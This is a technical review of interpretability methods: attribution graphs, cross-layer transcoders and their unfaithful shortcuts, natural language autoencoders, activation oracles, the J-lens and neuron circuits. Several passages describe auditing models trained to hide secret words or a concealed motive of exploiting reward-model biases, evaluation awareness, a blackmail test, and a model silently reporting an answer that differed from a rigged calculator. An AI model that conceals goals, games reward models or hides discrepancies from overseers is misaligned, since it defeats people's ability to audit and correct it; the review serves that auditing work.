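Even so, some predictions about the output have been correct. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital city. The Texas latents and the capital-naming latents both promote "Austin". A second path leads directly from Dallas to "Austin".

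If the model uses the Texas step, changing the state it represents should change the capital it names. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents represented California. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the Texas step, because the graph predicted a specific new answer and the model's later layers produced it.

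The experiment is weaker evidence of how much the answer normally depends on Texas. To change an output, the experimenters often had to push latents to negative values instead of zero, or activate them far more strongly than usual. Ameisen and colleagues also typically changed whole groups of latents at once and used the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. They call this kind of validation very coarse.

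One study of addition shows how coarse an attribution graph's explanation can be. For 36 + 59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the 6 in 36, the path for the size stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the latents for the 9 in 59, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in the first answer (9 + 9 = 18) but not the 1 in the second (6 + 6 = 12). The graph was right about which part of the answer would change but did not explain the new digit.

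Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published case studies are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats a graph as a hypothesis until someone confirms it by intervening on the model, and argues that this kind of work does not scale.

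Several groups have built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings, according to the joint report that Lindsey and colleagues introduced. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* recovered much of a known GPT-2 mechanism for comparing numbers, with hints that the transcoder decomposed it differently. Replications show that the results do not depend on one laboratory's code, but they cannot rule out an error that the training objective encourages, because every group that trains the same kind of transcoder would share it.

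### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Lange and colleagues, describes such an error. They built a tiny network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They set the weights by hand, so they knew exactly how the network works. The first layer has four neurons:

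$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ add up to 1 and $i$ is 0. The network therefore first compares each pair and then combines the results.

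A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. It used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four of them each respond to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and each writes both the first layer's output and the final answer. A per-layer transcoder can't do this, because its first-layer latents can write only to the first layer. Its second-layer latents learned to read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

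The two accounts make different predictions. In the example above, setting $e$ to 0 between the layers would lower the model's answer from 1 to 0. According to the CLT's graph, the answer comes straight from the inputs, so the same change should have no effect.

The shortcut reduces the usual sparsity penalty, which depends on the combined length of a latent's output directions and rises only slightly when directions are added. Suppose a latent has strength 1, the constant $c$ in the penalty is 1, and the latent writes a direction of length 1 to a single layer. The penalty is $\lambda \tanh(1)$, or about $0.76\lambda$. If the latent writes directions of the same length to four layers, their combined length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and the penalty rises only to $0.96\lambda$. Using four separate latents would bring the total penalty to $3.05\lambda$. The training objective therefore favours one early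 latent that supplies the results of several later steps, whether or not the model computes them that way.

The toy CLT matched its network's outputs every time and still left out a step, so matching outputs do not show that a replacement model includes every step. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) nevertheless rules out the transcoders as the reason a certain circuit did not appear, on the grounds that one replacement model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time.

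### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in a real model. In their per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", latents for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and the two kinds of latents then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph did not show this exchange. If it also happens in the original model, the shorter CLT graph is unfaithful.

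Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small to test whether CLTs shift computation towards early layers. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the predicted token in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs they came from all layers about equally. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

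The two tools can also suggest different explanations of the same behaviour. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer graph has one group of latents that promotes "sell" and related words, and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. Together they would produce the right word in the right form, which suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorised content. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list latents and suggests that the model only looks up a memorised text.

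Lange and colleagues tested whether the verb-list latents were real by writing 20 other prompts with such lists and 20 without. The latents were active on 11 of the prompts with lists and none of the prompts without. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on the verbs in an invented licence. The CLT therefore seems to have missed a general mechanism that the model uses to choose the form of the verb. But Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the model continues the licence, and that the CLT could be right about this case.

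When the work first appeared online, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example with values other than 1 and −1. Such an example is easy to construct for a simple lookup table whose four latents each compute something like $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, with the signs arranged for each of the four true cases. Their sum matches the network on all 16 original inputs, but with $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the network outputs 1 and the lookup table outputs 0. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two programs can multiply any numbers correctly by different methods.

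Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function and asked whether the missing step mattered. The reply was that a CLT is supposed to show how this particular network solved the task. A third reader had tried a version of the proposed remedy on Qwen 3, penalising the output directions for each layer separately, and found that it made little difference to the distribution of active latents across layers. If that informal result holds up, the way output directions are penalised may be only part of the explanation.

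### Memorised inputs

Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. A transcoder can do this exactly with two latents per number, and it normally learns to do so. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent for that whole input, which made it sparser because one latent could replace three, but the original layer does not treat that input specially.

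Suppose the new latent computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes its value to the first three outputs. On the repeated input it gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If $x_2$ falls to 0.5, the real layer gives 1, 0.5, 1, but the latent gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. A graph built from the latent would show each output depending on all three inputs, though in the real layer each depends on only one.

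These wrong dependencies show up in the derivatives, so Olah added a penalty for any difference between the transcoder's derivatives and the layer's. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised latent. Olah does not expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, because superposition would add small derivatives that a transcoder should ignore.

### Latents that enter or leave at the cutoff

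An intervention can also change which latents are active, and the usual graph does not predict this. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied this problem in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ latents with the highest scores.

Suppose that only the two highest-scoring of three latents are active, and the scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention in an earlier layer then lowers the second score to 2.8, so the third latent becomes active instead of the second.

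| Latent | Strength before | Usual graph's prediction | True strength after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

The graph gets the scores exactly right but the strengths almost completely wrong. Its error on the strengths is 0.97 by Li's measure, which is relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change at all would give an error of 1.

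Across five public pairs of autoencoders on small Pythia models, zeroing one latent changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the total change in strengths. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the score of every latent, including inactive ones, and then selects the top $k$ again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121.

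The margin graph predicted strengths better than the usual graph, but in Li's test it predicted the model's output less accurately. Li put the predicted strengths back into the model and measured the change in its preference for the verb that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 with the margin graph and 0.146 with the usual graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, which is lower than the margin graph's.

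This happens because swapping one latent for another can change the reconstruction much more than the activation has changed. In the example, the activation may barely move, but the autoencoder replaces 3.0 units of one direction with 2.9 units of another. The reconstruction error then changes too and cancels most of the jump. Li's test kept the old error, so nothing cancelled the jump. Much of the change in which latents are selected therefore seems to change how the autoencoder describes the activation, with little effect on what the model does.

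The problem is much smaller for ReLU autoencoders, whose latents increase gradually from zero. On the one ReLU pair that Li tested, the usual graph's median error was 0.075. The JumpReLU latents in Anthropic's CLTs jump at a threshold, but Li did not test any. For a few interventions, running the model again is simplest. It gives the exact answer and was faster in most of Li's timings.

### Different prompts and training runs

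Near-ties at the activation cutoff also make graphs from different training runs look less alike than they are. Li trained autoencoders from six seeds, wrote each latent from one run as a combination of a few latents from another, and used these combinations to rebuild one run's graph from the other's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the rebuilt graph scored 0.85 with all of the other run's latents available and 0.47 with only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop.

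Changing the prompt can have large effects too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became narrower as the CLT grew. Two graphs may therefore share no latents for a step that the model performs the same way both times.

Some recent results are more encouraging. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that attribution graphs for the same concept share a stable core of latents across prompts. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reworded questions for three open models and also found a core of comparatively stable nodes. These nodes still changed in strength by 41% on average, compared with 122% for randomly chosen nodes.

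*CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits from autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B twice, using different samples of text. Of all the connections found in either sample, 77% appeared in both for toxic text and 58% for sycophancy. Steering directions averaged over the latents in each circuit were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 between samples. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the individual connections are right.

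### What a graph leaves out

Because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, they can miss the most interesting part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" shows that the model copied the letter from the right option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. They then found three latents that seem to mark the correct option and confirmed by intervention that these matter to the answer. The usual perturbation tests would not reveal this gap, because they also hold attention fixed.

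Even when a graph shows that information moved between two tokens, many attention heads may have carried it. In an example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, more than 40 heads were needed to account for 80% of the attribution in an ordinary model, compared with five in a model trained to have sparse attention.

Error nodes hide other parts of the computation. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The CLT's training data probably included little text of this kind. Graphs may therefore be least informative for the unusual prompts that people use to get around a model's safety training.

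A latent that stays inactive can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which are active by default until latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these latents are off, but an ordinary attribution graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed latents by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works only if the researcher already has some idea which prompts to compare.

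A graph can also mislabel latents even when its connections are right. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each latent on all 10,000 problems with numbers below 100. They found that several labels they had based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had labelled a latent as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Nobody can list every case of a concept such as a harmful request, so such mistakes are much harder to find there.

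These gaps limit what one can conclude from a graph that shows nothing suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method might catch a model pursuing a hidden goal, but has a very significant chance of missing the computation that matters. They would treat a search that found no problem as only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

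## Descriptions of activations in plain language

Someone has to interpret latents and attribution graphs, but several newer methods turn an activation directly into words, usually with a second language model. Language models already process vectors of this kind, so a researcher can take an activation from the model under study and insert it into the second model's prompt as if it were a word.

### Asking questions about an activation

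Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both 2024), needed no training. The researcher inserts an activation from the target model into a prompt for a copy of that model, along with a question such as "What is the name of the city?", and reads the answer. LatentQA, also from 2024, trained the copy on questions with known answers. For example, if the target is instructed to talk like a pirate, the copy receives activations from that conversation and learns to answer questions about the assistant's tone.

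The describer is itself a language model, so its answers can come from its own knowledge instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested describers on facts such as a country's currency. A describer trained on LatentQA and given activations from Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time on average. The ordinary model did equally well when given only the text.

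They then taught a target model facts about invented people with invented foods, sports and countries. Describers that had not learned these facts never gave a correct answer. In the reverse test, the describer had learned such facts but the target had not, so the activations could not contain them. The describer still answered 27% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers in both cases were lucky guesses.

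Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on a much broader set of about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's instructions, some were yes-or-no classifications, and others asked for the words just before or after the activations. The oracle receives each activation $v$ at a placeholder token, where its own activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

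This scales $v$ to the length of $h$ before adding it, so that the oracle can handle activations of any size.

The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When a Llama model followed a secret encoded instruction, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of the four such auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best alternative, including methods that only prompt the model.

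Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test with invented people but real foods and sports. Oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training. The oracles had never seen these facts, so they must have got some information from the activations. An oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little information, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty.

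Oracles can also recover the nearby text from an activation and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues tested for this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). They collected 54 short passages that a model wrote both when a problem was complete and when it lacked necessary information, so the words were identical but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete, and it never correctly identified what was actually missing. When the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle did better, detecting the change before it was visible in the text.

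Oracles can also fail when the model used to train them already has the secret or behaviour they are meant to reveal. *When activation oracles learn not to read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from models with a secret word became unable to name that word, although a linear probe could still find it inside the oracle. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that an oracle trained from a model with an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour, and notes that developers may not have an earlier version of the model without it.

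### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker might simply say yes because that is plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training a describer without questions or labels. Their method, published by Anthropic in May 2026, has four steps:

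1. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from, reads only this description and produces a vector.
3. The software measures the squared distance between this vector and the original activation, which it has scaled to length one.
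4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small one.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass back through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. If the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and two descriptions lead to the reconstructions (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, so training favours the first description.

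This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompted to imagine what a language model would be tracking at a given point in the text. After this step, the reconstructions typically account for 30% to 40% of the variance of the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

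Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to reconstruct an activation after passing it through a bottleneck. A sparse autoencoder represents the activation with a few latents and reconstructs it as the sum of their directions. An NLA represents it with text, using any words but at most a few hundred of them. The text can express a relation, such as that the user writes in English but is really a Russian speaker, where a list of active latents might contain only "English" and "Russian". But the NLA's reconstruction is not a sum, so there is no direct way to tell what each phrase contributed.

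### What the descriptions reveal

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search for and find training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in Russian.

They also tested the descriptions by editing them. After the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

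In tests where the expected content of an activation was known, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model with the full text would do well on all these tests, so they are not evidence that NLAs reveal anything beyond what is in the text.

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is a harder case because the model often does not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure also rose or fell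 as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness. But in a test of whether the model would use blackmail, they counted fewer aware responses from the descriptions than from the model's own text. Even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion did not mention suspicion.

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented academic paper listing 52 biases of the reward models that score answers during training. The model had learned to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour.

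According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. But when agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

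The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already learned about the invented paper. Its mentions of reward-model bias may therefore have come partly from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. They would still help an auditor, but they are weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

### How a false description can pass the test

NLA descriptions contain many plausible but false statements. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt. A description of a different text, about Korean history, named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, while the descriptions became less well written. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and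 a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. These findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can check, but there is no comparable check for claims about the model's reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a certain king whenever a text is about his dynasty, even if the text doesn't mention him. The reconstructor learns to treat the name as a sign of the dynasty and rebuilds the activation well, so removing a false mention of the king would make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject hurt it more than deleting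 unrelated ones.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction score depends on a description's details. Dingeto took descriptions from a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B and replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. The original descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and only about 2% of the replacements noticeably lowered the score. This is a lower bound, because the test misses some real dependence. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend on the description's general subject.

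Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction relied on. A reconstructor trained separately mostly ignored this wording but still used the true claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. These tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss one in which a false statement stands for something else, since the false statement would survive translation.

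In an independent project, Chalnev developed a method very similar to NLAs. Its descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back works, but not that the descriptions are good. Linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

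However, NLA descriptions do draw on more than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve fine-tuned models that were hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The models never wrote the word, so the verbalizer could not have copied it, though it might have inferred it from their hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also found that NLAs usually work on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target model without retraining.

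The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s. The verbalizer then generates about 500 tokens for each description, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### From the logit lens to the J-lens

A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words using the target model's own weights. Because no model writes a description of the activation, the output can't contain an invented explanation. The oldest version, the logit lens (2020), takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the step that normally follows the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This works fairly well in late layers, but the results are often meaningless in earlier layers because the model represents the same concepts along different directions there.

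Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It first translates the activation into the directions that the last layer uses. To find the translation for layer $\ell$, they measured how a tiny change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at token $t$ changes the final residual stream at that token and every later one, $t'$. The averages over all these positions and 1,000 prompts form a matrix:

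$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

The J-lens multiplies the activation by $J_\ell$ and then scores the tokens as usual. Leaving out this multiplication gives the logit lens.

Suppose the last layer represents "web" as (1, 0) and "spider" as (0, 1), and the activation at a middle layer is (1, 0). The logit lens gives "web" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 0. But if the layers in between usually swap the two coordinates, $J_\ell$ swaps them too, so the translated activation is (0, 1). The J-lens then correctly gives "spider" a score of 1 and "web" a score of 0.

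On a single prompt, the effect of changing an activation also depends on how the model is using the concept there. Averaging over many prompts isolates the words that the activation generally makes more likely, either immediately or later in the text. The tuned lens, an earlier refinement of the logit lens, is instead trained to translate activations into the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the answer and miss the intermediate steps.

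### The J-space

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that one can build from a small number of these directions, typically up to 25. They found that about 25 directions were active at a time in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that these accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the activations.

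This small part has a large effect on reasoning. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the "spider" component with an "ant" component changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

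To test whether the J-space was special, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for the middle step without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split each direction into its J-space part, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 cases, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its original value, the answer changed as predicted in only 6%. A method that aims to explain as much variance as possible would give little weight to the part that had the most effect on the answer here.

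Other tasks do not depend on the J-space. After the model read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed its example of a famous author in the passage's language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space directions throughout the middle layers reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step to nearly zero, but hardly changed scores for sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

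Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), by an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, leaves open whether the analogy holds but accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. The reviewer reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B and expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others.

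### No list of parts and no graph

These methods describe an activation in readable text without dividing the model into parts. An NLA has no dictionary of latents that researchers could count or compare between training runs. Its verbalizer also samples its words at random, so two descriptions of the same activation can differ.

The J-lens draws its descriptions from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept that no single token names may not appear at all. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. There are more directions than dimensions, so the same activation has many possible decompositions, and the reviewer sees nothing canonical about the approach.

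The methods also don't show how one activation leads to the next. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculator that they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, but the researchers needed an attribution graph to check this. The graph showed that the model drew on both numbers when it wrote its answer, and more strongly on the one it had computed itself.

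## Neurons and weight components as the units

Researchers can use a language model's neurons as units without training a second network to find them. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, and everyone who studies the model gets the same set. Most researchers nevertheless switched to learned dictionaries, and in 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake. A smaller line of work looks for units in the model's weights instead.

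### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Shone and Dunlap list three reasons: many neurons are polysemantic, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact seems to involve many neurons.

Early measurements were discouraging too. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

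In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with a baseline that kept neurons above a cut-off and set the rest to zero. At the same sparsity, transcoders did better on every measure, including reconstruction and how well the model still predicted text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, an October 2026 paper by Shabalin and Piotrowski, found the same on Gemma 3 4B, where the strongest neurons reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than always guessing its average would.

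A layer's own neurons can do this badly because many weak neurons can together have a large effect on the output. Suppose two strong neurons each add 5 to one coordinate of the output, while 1,000 weak ones each subtract 0.009. The real output is 1, but the two strong neurons alone give 10. A transcoder with two active latents would learn to give 1, because it is trained to reproduce the layer's output using only its active latents.

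Arora and colleagues object that this baseline did not show how much the transcoders added to attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues never ran their tracing method with neurons in place of latents.

### Circuits built from neurons

To see how one traces a circuit through neurons, it helps to know that those in most current models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons described at the start. Each takes two readings of the residual stream, called the gate $g$ and the up value $u$, and multiplies them:

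$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. If $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, the neuron's value is 5.7. If $u$ is −2 instead, the value is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. If $g = -3$ and $u = 2$, the gate is nearly closed and the value is only −0.3. Positive and negative values often occur on different kinds of text, so recent work counts each neuron as two units, called poles.

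Arora and colleagues tested neurons on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "like" to "likes". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences. Then they kept the top ones, set all the others to their average values, and measured the preference on 40 new pairs:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

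Here $m$ is the preference for the right verb form, and "nothing" means every unit is at its average. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 4.8 for the circuit and 1 for "nothing", the score is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, counting a neuron twice if it mattered at two tokens. Ablating only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits of autoencoder latents were no smaller.

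Two changes from earlier work produced this result. Some earlier comparisons used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, whose axes are largely arbitrary. Using the hidden units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also estimated influence with RelP, which treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each gate as constants, much as an attribution graph does. When a neuron multiplies two numbers, RelP also halves the credit each one gets. If 3 times 2 gives 6, multiplying each number by its gradient credits each with 6, a total of 12. RelP credits each with 3, so the total is 6.

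They then repeated the Dallas experiment from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, using the chat version of Llama. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. These matched groups in Anthropic's graph, although the model and the kind of unit were different. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state on a majority of 50 such questions.

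This is good evidence that these neurons matter, but weaker evidence that people can read neuron circuits. Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for, and the groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Connections are a bigger problem, since it took about 100,000 of them to get above 80% faithfulness on the agreement task. A follow-up by the same team automates much of the grouping and labelling.

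### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Neurons and transcoders may give similar circuits because transcoders partly relearn the neurons. For many latents in their transcoder graphs, Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed a neuron in the same prompt's neuron graph that responded to the same text and promoted the same words.

They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder weights and its output direction both resemble those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined, neuron features form a distinct cluster. Neuron features are rare in early layers. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they make up 6% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. They account for 58% to 83% of all latent activations in those layers, because a typical neuron feature is active more than ten times as often as other latents.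 Their share of the dictionary increases with model size partly because larger models have more neurons to copy, while the dictionaries stay the same width.

The copies are not exact. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron. But a copy was rarely active when its neuron was only weakly active, and how strongly the neuron was active predicted whether the copy was active, with a median AUC of at least 0.977.

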